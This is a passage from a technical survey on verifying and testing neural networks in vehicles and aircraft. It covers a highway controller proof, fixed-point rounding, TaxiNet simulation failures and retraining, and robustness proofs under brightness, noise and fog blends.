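For some purposes it is enough to prove what Grese and Pasareanu call targeted robustness, which rules out one particular wrong label instead of all of them. Their example is a proof that the network does not label a fast reaction as slow. Ruling out the reverse error is more important for safety, because if the network predicts a fast reaction from a slow driver, the car may request help too late. The verifier can also vary one input at a time to find which measurement most easily changes the prediction.

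Grese and Pasareanu also suggest generating more examples from each counterexample and retraining the network on them, but they give no results. The new examples would need labels. Taking the label of the nearest recording assumes that drivers with similar measurements react alike, which may well be false near the edge of a cluster.

The regions can also serve as a run-time monitor. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) describes a plan to lower the estimated attention level whenever the sensor data fall outside the regions verified as robust. This part of SafeSCAD was still under development at the time. The approach is cautious, but a driver with unusual measurements might receive many unnecessary warnings. SafeSCAD also relies on a lane-keeping system that can bring the car to a safe state if the driver does not respond, so a wrong prediction should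 not cause a crash on its own.

The monitor can't detect a difference between the simulator and the road. The data for *DeepTake* came from a low-fidelity driving simulator, and drivers may behave differently in a real car. If a driver's measurements lie in a safe region but the driver reacts more slowly than people did in the simulator, the network gives a stable but wrong prediction.

### Highway driving: every failure region of a controller

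*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) analyzes a network that controls a car but does no perception. The simulator gives the network the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the network makes the car brake, keep its speed or accelerate. The case is relevant here because the analysis found every region of the domain where the network breaks its specification, and the researchers then changed the training.

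#### A specification for an unlimited trip

The proof concerns a car that follows another on a single lane. A state is safe only if the car could still avoid a collision when the car in front brakes as hard as possible. Let x and v be the position and speed of the network's car, x′ and v′ those of the car in front, and L the length of a car. If the network's car can always brake with at least b, and the car in front with at most B, the condition is

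x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B).

Suppose both cars brake at 5 metres per second squared and are 5 metres long. The network's car needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and the car in front needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The distance between their positions must therefore exceed 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 metres.

The network must choose actions that keep this condition true. If it chooses an action once per second, a car that keeps its speed travels another 30 metres before it can brake, so keeping speed is allowed only at distances above 85 metres. Between 55 and 85 metres, the car must brake. Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that a car that obeys these rules from a safe starting state never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts. By comparison, the proofs by Geng and colleagues for a balancing pole covered 0.4 seconds.

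The remaining step is to prove that the network satisfies the rules in every safe state. The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, which most verifiers cannot handle, so Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV. If a proof fails, NCubeV can list all the regions with counterexamples. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, so the cells here are determined by where the network fails rather than by a grid chosen in advance.

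#### The failed proof and the simulator

Before the proof, Prebet and colleagues found that the networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. The "brake" action only lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and still speed up. They therefore trained a new network whose actions directly set the acceleration.

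The proof for this network failed. NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions, which took 3.6 hours to compute. Breaking a rule doesn't always lead to a crash, because the car in front may not brake. Prebet and colleagues therefore started simulations from an example in each region. With the simulator's normal traffic, they found 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car in front made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

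Ordinary tests with normal traffic had given no sign of this. In 1,000 simulated trips from safe starting states with a hard-braking car in front, however, the network crashed 996 times. Prebet and colleagues traced the failures to three gaps in the training simulator:

- The cars in front rarely made emergency stops, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.
- The network's own car always braked with full force, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.
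- The simulator probably started trips from only a small part of the safe states.

They then changed the training to require at least 80% of the trips to start in states that satisfy the safety condition, and to make a car begin an emergency stop with a probability of 15% at each control step. They also assumed a fixed braking strength of 5 metres per second squared and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. They used the counterexamples to identify what the simulator lacked, not as training data.

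The new network had no crashes in 1,000 trips with a hard-braking car in front. It was still not proved safe:

| | First network | Network after changed training |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the specification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found with emergency stops | 3,593 | 8,713 |

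The 1,000 trips without a crash are the strongest of these results as evidence that the training helped. But they only limit the crash rate to about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for trips drawn in the same way, and Prebet and colleagues then found thousands of starting states that lead to crashes. The smaller number of regions does not show an improvement, because the specifications differ and a few large regions can cover more of the domain than many small ones. Each search started from its own network's counterexamples, so the crash counts do not show that the network got worse.

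A few of these crashes were simulator errors. In 181 cases with normal traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the car crashed even when it braked at once, which contradicts the proof. The simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. But in almost all of these cases, the network's own choice of action still led to a crash.

The researchers also showed how to use an unproven network safely, with a run-time monitor that checks each action against the rules and brakes the car if the action violates them. When the car in front braked hard, the monitor reduced the first network's crashes from 996 in 1,000 trips to none.

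In a real car, the positions and speeds would come from sensors and perception networks. If the perceived distance can be 5 metres too large, the controller in the example might keep its speed at a true distance of 82 metres, because the perceived distance would be 87 metres. Its limit would have to rise from 85 to 90 metres to allow for this error. A proven error bound for the perception network, like those in the camera cases, would determine the size of this margin.

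### From trained network to fixed-point code

Verifiers usually treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers. Small embedded processors often use fixed-point arithmetic instead, in which every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step. With six binary digits after the point, the step is 1/64. A proof about the trained network may not hold for the rounded version on the chip.

Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs and two neurons:

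f = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y).

The network's requirement is f ≥ 2.7 when x = 0.749 and y = 0.498. In ordinary arithmetic, the neurons give 0.004 and 2.741, so f is 2.745 and the network meets the requirement.

In steps of 1/64, x is 47.94 steps and y is 31.87 steps. If the processor cuts off the fractions, they become 47/64 and 31/64. The neurons then give

2x − 3y = (94 − 93)/64 = 1/64,
x + 4y = (47 + 124)/64 = 171/64.

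Their sum is 172/64 = 2.6875, which breaks the requirement and matches the 2.687 that Sena and colleagues report. If the processor rounds to the nearest step instead, the inputs become 48/64 and 32/64, and f is 176/64 = 2.75, which meets the requirement. The result depends on the rounding rule as well as the number of digits.

One remedy is to prove the requirement with a margin. Cutting off the fractions lowers each input by less than 1/64, so f in this network falls by less than 5/64, or about 0.078. A proof that f is at least 2.78 would therefore show that the six-digit version also meets the requirement. The actual value of 2.745 is too low, but with 12 digits after the point, f can fall by only about 0.001, and the network meets the requirement easily.

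The weights in this example are whole numbers, so they need no rounding. A trained network has fractional weights, and every multiplication can add a rounding error, so the margin has to cover the errors from all layers. Numbers can also overflow by becoming too large for the available digits. Some implementations replace smooth functions with a table of stored values, which adds more error.

Sena and colleagues avoid needing a margin by analysing the program itself, down to individual bits. In networks that recognise images of vowels, they found inputs that cause misclassification in about 86% of 21 test cases. However, the median running time was around 46 hours. At that rate, even the 400 cells of the lane-marker grid would take about two years on one machine, so a margin is more practical for a whole ODD. In the ACAS Xu map, a verified cell would keep its status if the score for "clear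 of conflict" leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. Cells with a smaller lead would become undecided until someone analysed the fixed-point version.

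## An aircraft taxiing by camera: failures found in simulation and used for retraining

When a perception network is too large for the proofs described so far, engineers can run the whole system in a simulator under many conditions and record where it fails. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues then retrained the network and tested it again. Serrano and colleagues had proposed the same steps for their lane-marker network but had not carried them out.

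### The task and the closed loop

TaxiNet's camera is mounted on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the plane and the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the plane's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the plane moves, and the camera takes the next image. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers, five of them convolutional.

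In their own work on a taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues use this steering rule:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Here p is the estimated cross-track error in metres, θ the estimated heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. If the plane is 2 metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, the controller steers 1.48 degrees to the left.

Under this rule, if the network always places the plane 1.5 metres too far to the right, the controller keeps correcting until the estimate is zero, which leaves the plane 1.5 metres to the left of the centreline. A constant heading error of about 2.5 degrees has the same effect, because 0.44 × 2.5 is about 0.74 × 1.5. Errors that change sign from one image to the next largely cancel out because the plane responds slowly, so in a closed loop a small persistent error can be worse than a larger one that fluctuates.

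Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To get more varied tests, Fremont and colleagues let it start up to 8 metres from the centreline and weakened the requirement. The plane had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

Each run also gets a score ρ, which for this requirement works out as

ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline between seconds 10 and 30).

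A score of 0.4 means the plane was never more than 1.1 metres off in that period, while a score of −30 means it strayed 31.5 metres, well off the runway.

### Describing the domain in Scenic

The tests need a description of the domain from which a program can draw conditions. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Their program sets six conditions:

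| Condition | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm | even |
| Rain | none, or 25% to 100% | none in two thirds of the runs, otherwise even |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy | any type without rain, only matching types with rain |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m | even |
| Starting distance from the centreline | up to 8 m either side | even |
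| Starting angle | up to 30° either side | even |

A plain grid over these ranges would include heavy rain from a clear sky. A Scenic program can avoid this by making the choice of clouds depend on the rain.

The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images and the plane's motion. The tested rain levels start at 25% because X-Plane did not seem to draw any rain below that, so the tests include no light rain. The team also varied a tyre mark on the runway at first, but removed it because it made almost no difference.

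Tests can miss a failure entirely if they cover too narrow a range of conditions. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports 400 random simulations of another taxi controller under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds, the plane was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline. However, all the runs were set between 9 am and 3 pm, and TaxiNet performed worst in the early morning.

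### Searching for failures

Falsification is the search for conditions under which a system breaks its specification. Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*. Each test has four steps:

1. A sampler chooses a value for every condition in the Scenic program.
2. X-Plane sets up the scene, and TaxiNet steers the plane for 30 seconds.
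3. VerifAI computes ρ and stores it in a table together with the conditions.
4. If the sampler uses feedback, it takes the score into account when choosing the next test.

The simplest sampler draws values at random. A Halton sampler follows a fixed sequence that fills the domain more evenly than random numbers, which leave gaps and clumps by chance. A cross-entropy sampler shifts probability towards values that have produced failures. With any of these samplers, a cell where no failures were found has been tested but not proven free of them.

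Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers how it had chosen the training images, so they searched without knowing where gaps were likely. They later received the training details, trained their own version of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments. The results were similar, and all the published numbers come from this second round.

Failures were easy to find. Over more than 4,000 random runs, totaling about 33 hours of simulated taxiing, the plane met the requirement in only 55.2% of cases and left the runway in 9.1%.

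### From failures to causes

These runs are too few to judge every combination of conditions. Dividing the time into half-hours, the runway into 100-metre stretches and the clouds into their six types already gives 24 × 20 × 6 = 2,880 cells, or fewer than 1.5 runs per cell. Each half-hour alone has about 167 runs, so Fremont and colleagues plotted ρ against one or two conditions at a time. VerifAI can also group similar failures automatically, but the researchers could see the groups in the plots.

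TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but failed consistently in the early morning, which was attributed to dim light. Its performance was similar from all starting points along the runway except those between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the plane veered off the runway. An airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and the simulated images showed that the centreline and edge markings disappear at the crossing. Some of the remaining failures came from starts at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.

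The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under a clear sky. Brightness alone could not explain this, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared the images and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

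To test this explanation, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon, but only when shadows were on. An experiment on a real runway could not have removed the shadow while leaving everything else unchanged.

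A failure in a closed loop can also come from the controller. Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed tests with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the plane met the requirement every time. None of the failures would therefore have happened without the network's wrong estimates. The test does not examine whether another controller might have handled the same wrong estimates better.

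### New training images and their effect

For the first retraining, the researchers drew new conditions from the same Scenic program and took one image from each scene. They used the same training settings and the same number of training and validation images as for the original network. They trained a second network on conditions from the Halton sampler. Unlike training with interval bounds, this retraining changes only the images, not the error that training minimizes.

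Both networks performed about equally well throughout the day and under every type of cloud, but still handled the intersection badly. For a third network, the specialised one, the researchers changed where along the runway the training images came from:

| Stretch of runway | Share of images, even sampling | Share of images, specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 400 m | 20% | 35% |
| 400 to 1,200 m | 40% | 10% |
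| 1,200 to 1,600 m (with the intersection) | 20% | 50% |
| 1,600 to 2,000 m | 20% | 5% |

They included more images from the first 400 metres because the retrained network also had some difficulty there. The overall results were:

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
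| Specialised | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement, 27 of the 31 percentage points, came from drawing the training images from the whole domain. The failures had shown that the original network did not cover this domain, but they did not yet influence the choice of new images. With about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance. The share of runs that left the runway fell from 3.9% to 0.6%, which is too large a drop to be chance in the test runs, though a lucky training run could explain part of it.

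The specialised network rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still usually strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, it performed worse than the other two retrained networks, unsurprisingly, since 60% of the runway's length had only a quarter as many training images as before. The overall share of successful runs could still rise because the comparison along the runway uses the median of ρ. If the median falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the plane strays further from the centreline, but a typical run still meets the requirement.

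The intersection also cannot account for all the remaining failures. If the specialised network was also tested on 4,000 runs, 560 of them (14%) failed. Only about 300 of the 4,000 runs would have started between 1,350 and 1,500 metres, so at least 260 of the failed runs would have started elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

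#### Extra images that made the network worse

The cross-entropy sampler can find the weak stretches without a person looking at plots. Over about 1,200 runs on the randomly sampled network, it put 79% of the probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, 16% on starts between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% on starts in the first 200 metres.

The researchers then tried adding such images to the existing set instead of building a new one. They took the network that had scored 82%, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it for 20 more passes. The added images came from the failure distribution or from the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 metres, except in one comparison version, where they came from the whole domain.

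| Extra images | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| From the whole domain | 85% |
| From the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| From the intersection | 73% |

The extra images were less useful than an equal number of ordinary images would have been. Without the comparison network, the 82% in the third row would look as if the extra images had had no effect.

The 73% is harder to explain. The 200 metres around the intersection supplied about 10% of the original images, so after the enlargement they supplied 30 out of every 120, or 25%. In the specialised set, half of the images came from a 400-metre stretch, so the same 200 metres also supplied 25%. Yet the network trained on the enlarged set scored 73% and the one trained on the specialised set scored 86%, although the enlarged set kept all the original images from the rest of the runway.

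The two networks also differed in how they were trained and validated. The specialised network was trained on a new set and kept validation images from the whole domain, whereas the other continued from a finished network and had intersection images added to its validation set as well. If validation results determined which version of the network was kept, the added images may have led to the selection of one that did well at the intersection and badly elsewhere. The missing markings may also have led the network to rely on other cues that misled it on the rest of the runway. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

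### A procedure for retraining from a map

The TaxiNet results suggest the following procedure:

1. Divide the domain into cells coarse enough for each to get a few hundred closed-loop runs. Fix a pass rate in advance, and mark cells below it as failed.
2. Repeat the failed runs with true values in place of the network's estimates. If they still fail, new images alone will not solve the problem. Also check whether the images contain what the network needs, since no amount of training will make a hidden centreline visible.
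3. Draw new conditions inside each failed cell and take labelled images there. Copies of the few counterexamples already found would teach the network too little about the rest of the cell.
4. Keep the training images from the reliable cells, and use validation images from the whole domain.
5. Retrain the network. Train a comparison network with the same number of extra images, drawn from the whole domain.
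6. Test both networks in every cell under fresh conditions, and compare each cell with its old result.

The cells can be coarse. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides TaxiNet's cross-track error into five ranges of 3.2 metres and its heading error into three ranges of about 23 degrees. Starting 200 runs in each of these 15 cells would take 25 hours of simulated taxiing.

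The last step catches cells that used to be reliable and now fail. Here is an invented example with 200 fresh runs per cell, in which a cell is reliable if the plane meets the requirement in at least 95% of them:

| Cell | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, open runway | 40% | 96% | now reliable |
| Early morning, intersection | 10% | 70% | still fails |
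| Late morning, open runway | 99% | 98% | still reliable |
| Late morning, intersection | 30% | 85% | still fails |
| Afternoon, open runway | 97% | 88% | newly failing |
| Afternoon, intersection | 20% | 80% | still fails |
| Average | 49% | 86% | |

The average rises by 37 points, but failures on the open runway in the afternoon quadruple, from 6 to 24 in 200 runs. An engineer who looked only at the average would miss this and put the new network into service. The new network should not replace the old one until further training has corrected this problem or the makers have removed afternoons from the ODD.

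Chance can also make a cell appear to fail. If the true failure rate in a cell is 3%, a test of 100 runs will show more than 5 failures about 8% of the time. On a map with 20 such cells, one or two would seem to have got worse even if nothing had changed. It therefore makes sense to retest a newly failing cell with more runs. Those runs, and the tests after every further round of training, should use new conditions. Otherwise, the engineers gradually fit the network to their test set.

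Results for object detection show how an average can hide such losses. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) compares detectors trained with and without synthetic weather images. In one set of results for fog, the score for vehicles rose from 0.515 to 0.558, while the score for pedestrians fell from 0.277 to 0.236. The average over the four types of object hardly changed, from 0.255 to 0.256. Pedestrians also scored lower at night, in rain, in snow and in normal weather. The drop is smaller than the stated uncertainty of either score in fog, snow and normal weather, somewhat larger in rain, and about twice as large at night.

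Giving difficult conditions more weight in training is a common idea. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), which presents a dataset for estimating distances from driving images, recommends it for night and rain in the final phase of training but does not test it. The 73% for TaxiNet is a reason to check the remaining conditions before assuming that it works.

### Whether simulated failures are real ones

TaxiNet's failures, retraining images and measured improvement all came from the same simulator, X-Plane. The real aircraft may fail in other situations, and the retrained network may have improved only on X-Plane's images.

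Fremont and colleagues argue that the failures they found could easily arise in the real world, unlike those caused by tiny changes to individual pixels. Real planes do cast shadows and real runways do cross, but they did not test on an aircraft whether a camera image of a shadow would mislead the network as much as X-Plane's version did. Real taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and paint spots. The finding that a tyre mark hardly mattered applies only to the mark they drew in the simulator.

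Boeing has since tested a machine-learning system for automated taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, as Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. But Boeing (2025) describes the conditions there as pristine and says its team recreated normal airport activity digitally. Even perfect performance at such a site would therefore be little evidence of how the system handles worn markings or busy taxiways.

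*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) directly compares simulated and real tests of a self-driving car. The researchers used VerifAI and Scenic to simulate the car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates on the road, in a detailed copy of a California test track. In about 2% of 1,294 simulated tests, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests and repeated them on the real track with a dummy.

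| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe (5 tests) | 15 | 1 |

The simulated failures were a good guide to where real ones might occur, and in one track run the car hit the dummy. But with only eight runs, the true share of unsafe ones could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. Only one run was unsafe among the tests that were safe in simulation. It was a near miss at 1.94 metres, where the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres.

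The researchers also ran the simulator with the conditions recorded on the track. At the worst point, the simulated and real paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same test. They conclude that the simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

Their study contains little evidence about perception. Of the six unsafe runs on the track, they attribute four to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Only the collision came from a failure to detect the pedestrian. For a network like TaxiNet, whose failures all involve perception, the quality of the images probably matters more.

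### Driving networks before and after retraining

Two recent studies report results separately for each condition for networks that steer cars from camera images. Both retrained on images with a wide range of artificial disturbances, such as blur, noise and fog, rather than choosing new images from a map of failures, so they show what untargeted retraining can do.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested their retrained network in a simulator's own weather, which was not part of the retraining. The share of roads it completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 64% to 78% in normal weather. The percentages are consistent with 14 test roads, although the study mentions 15, so a single road changes a result by about seven points. Steering became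 less smooth in every condition except fog. A map that recorded only completed roads would show the improvements but not the loss of smoothness.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, moved from the simulator to a full-size Volkswagen on a public street 450 metres long. They doubled the training set by adding one disturbed copy of each image, and kept all the originals. The disturbances were artificial, but the test conditions were real. Each network drove the street three times per condition:

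| Condition | Completed, original network | Completed, retrained network | Average cross-track error, original | Average cross-track error, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 | 1.34 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 | 1.12 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 | 1.47 |

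The street has no lane markings, so the researchers measured cross-track error from a reference area based on three normal drives. The retrained network did better in every row of the results table, which is good evidence that artificial images can help with real conditions. The results are much weaker evidence of how reliable the network is in each condition. Three successes in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% in that condition. Training and testing also took place on the same street, although in different seasons. The researchers did not train a comparison network with an equal number of extra ordinary images, which alone had improved TaxiNet's result by three points.

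The same study also found that errors on recorded images are a poor guide to failures on the road. The correlation between the two was moderate (0.56), but none of the five disturbances with the largest steering errors on recordings were among the five that caused the most failures in the car. On recordings, JPEG compression caused less than half the average error of artificial raindrops. On the road, it made the car oversteer at three of the four strengths tested, while the car coped with artificial raindrops even at full strength. Engineers who judge cells by single images may therefore retrain for the wrong conditions. This is a reason to use closed-loop runs, as Fremont and colleagues did.

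The original network then failed in all three runs with real raindrops. The route for the artificial raindrops was shorter, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, a map based on the artificial raindrops would have listed raindrops as a condition the network had passed.

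## Steering in fog, at night and in low sun: proofs between tested conditions

A driving test in fog takes place at one density, and a network that works at two densities may still fail at one in between. More tests narrow these gaps but cannot eliminate them. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that is right when an image is rotated by 30 degrees and by 30.00009 degrees, but could still be wrong at an angle between the two. A verifier can check the whole range if engineers can describe the disturbance with one or two numbers.

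### An Airbus classifier under changes of brightness, contrast and noise

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this for a prototype from Airbus. The network takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, recorded from a taxiing aircraft, and decides whether it shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). For those 1,145 images, the researchers checked whether the class stays the same under three kinds of change, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

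- Brightness adds the same number, between −β and β, to every pixel.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.
- Noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε, which gives the ball of pixel changes described earlier.

A change in brightness or contrast depends on a single unknown number. An extra layer in front of the network computes the changed image from that number, so an ordinary verifier can treat the number as the input. Mohapatra and colleagues built such layers for hue, saturation and rotation, among other changes. They could guarantee ranges 100 to 1,000 times wider than when they let each pixel vary independently within a ball that enclosed the same changes.

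Elboher and colleagues wanted a verdict for every combination of six brightness limits and five noise limits, which makes 30 queries per image. They skipped many of these queries because a larger limit allows every image that a smaller one does, so a counterexample also applies to all larger limits and a proof to all smaller ones. Their algorithm starts with the largest noise limit and the smallest brightness limit. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm marks all larger brightness limits at that noise limit as failing and moves to the next smaller noise limit. If the verifier finds a proof, the algorithm marks all smaller noise limits at that brightness limit as proved and moves to the next larger brightness limit.

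This took 13,231 queries, or about 12 per image, and the other 59% of the verdicts followed without a query. A binary search over the contrast limits saved 62% of the queries. The shortcut works for nested ranges but not for adjacent cells, since a proof for sun heights of 6 to 9 degrees implies nothing about 3 to 6 degrees.

Noise harmed the classifier most. Of the 1,097 images for which the brightness and noise analysis was completed, 958 (87%) provably kept their class with brightness changes of up to 0.5 and no noise. With noise of up to 0.05 and no brightness change, the verifier found proofs for only 235 (21%) and counterexamples for 325. At a noise limit of 0.1, 14 proofs remained. With contrast changes of up to 50%, the verifier found proofs for 839 of the 1,145 images (73%).

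This ranking partly follows from the definitions. A noise ball of size 0.05 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.05, so the network cannot be more robust to noise than to brightness at the same limit. The verifier also searches for the most harmful combination of independent changes to 1,024 pixels, which random sensor noise would almost never produce. The fuel-injection sensor showed a similar gap between random noise and the worst case. The Airbus result is therefore weak evidence that sensor noise is a greater danger at an airport than changing light.

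### Blending a clear image with a foggy one

Fog, night and shadow change an image in more complicated ways than a uniform brightness shift. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) therefore uses the driving simulator CARLA to produce these conditions. It uses two roads: a highway loop, driven in both directions, and a 2.3-kilometre lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. A simulated Tesla Model 3 drives at a constant 20 mph (8.94 metres per second). The network controls only the steering, which it updates five times a second using one forward camera. A conventional controller takes the car through the arterial road's two junctions, which are excluded from the results.

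The four conditions are clear weather, fog, night and low sun. In the low-sun condition on the arterial road, the sun is so low that the terrain shades the whole road, and unlike at night, no headlights light it. The study therefore does not cover the glare that affected the lane camera.

For each of many positions along the road, Ghalan and colleagues rendered a clear image and an image in the other condition from exactly the same camera pose. They then defined a family of images between the two:

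x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A pixel with the value 0.2 in the clear image and 0.6 in fog has the value 0.4 at strength s = 0.5. Every pixel depends on the same s, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, had used the same kind of blend for handwritten digits, and described the images along the line as having different amounts of fog. But a blend is not the same as thinner fog. In the usual formula for fog, a share t of an object's contrast survives, and t falls exponentially with distance. Suppose that full fog leaves 55% of the contrast of a lane marking 10 metres ahead and 5% at 50 metres. The formula then gives these shares:

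| | Marking 10 m ahead | Marking 50 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full fog | 55% | 5% |
| Fog of half the density | 74% | 22% |
| Blend with s = 0.5 | 77% | 52% |

The blend leaves the distant marking more than twice as visible as real fog of half the density would. Changing the blend's strength doesn't fix this, because a blend that reduces the distant marking to 22% also reduces the near one to 63%. For night, the middle of the range has no real counterpart, because a blend of a daylit road with the same road under headlights looks more like a double exposure than dusk.

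Ghalan and colleagues had first tried the fog formula, then abandoned it. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation on the road, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. An image can evidently look right and still have the wrong effect on the steering. The blends could have the same problem. Both ends of each blend are simulator images, but the researchers do not report comparing the middle with fog rendered at a lower density.

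They also rejected a dataset of real photographs taken in good and bad weather, because the two photographs in each pair came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint and scene. They had to leave out rain because CARLA's rain varies randomly from moment to moment, which a blend of two fixed images cannot represent.

### Sixteen intervals of strength

The verifier is CROWN, the basic form of the tool that won the 2025 competition. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced it as a form of bound propagation that encloses each neuron's function between two straight lines. If the number v entering a ReLU can range from a negative a to a positive b, the output is at least 0 and at most

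b(v − a)/(b − a).

These lines keep some of the connection between neurons that simple ranges lose. The toy network in the first section computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and simple ranges gave an upper limit of 2. The two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, and they add up to 1, the true maximum.

In larger networks, the lines leave some slack. The upper line can lie above the ReLU by as much as a quarter of b − a, but only if the neuron switches on somewhere in the range. Ghalan and colleagues therefore divided the strength range into 16 intervals, computed bounds for each and kept the worst. As with Tiler's smaller tiles, narrower intervals give tighter bounds. With only four intervals, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the allowed steering error. A more elaborate version of CROWN took much longer to run but tightened the bounds very little.

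An exact answer is also possible for a straight blend, because the output of a ReLU network follows a chain of straight segments as s increases. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculate where each segment begins and ends, often within seconds for networks of over 60,000 units. On an ACAS Xu network, they found a range of distances with the advisory "strong left" inside a "weak left" region, which evenly spaced samples had missed. Applied to the steering networks, this method would give the exact worst strength at each position, so a failed proof could not be due to loose bounds.

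### From the width of the lane to a steering tolerance

A bound on steering has to be compared with a limit, which Ghalan and colleagues derived from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres of room on each side. This is the limit on the cross-track error, here the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

Suppose the steering angle is wrong by a constant Δ, in radians. At speed v and with a distance L between the axles, the car's heading drifts by vΔ/L per second. After t seconds the heading is off by vΔt/L, so the car moves sideways at v²Δt/L. Adding this up over T seconds gives the sideways error

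y = v²T²Δ/(2L).

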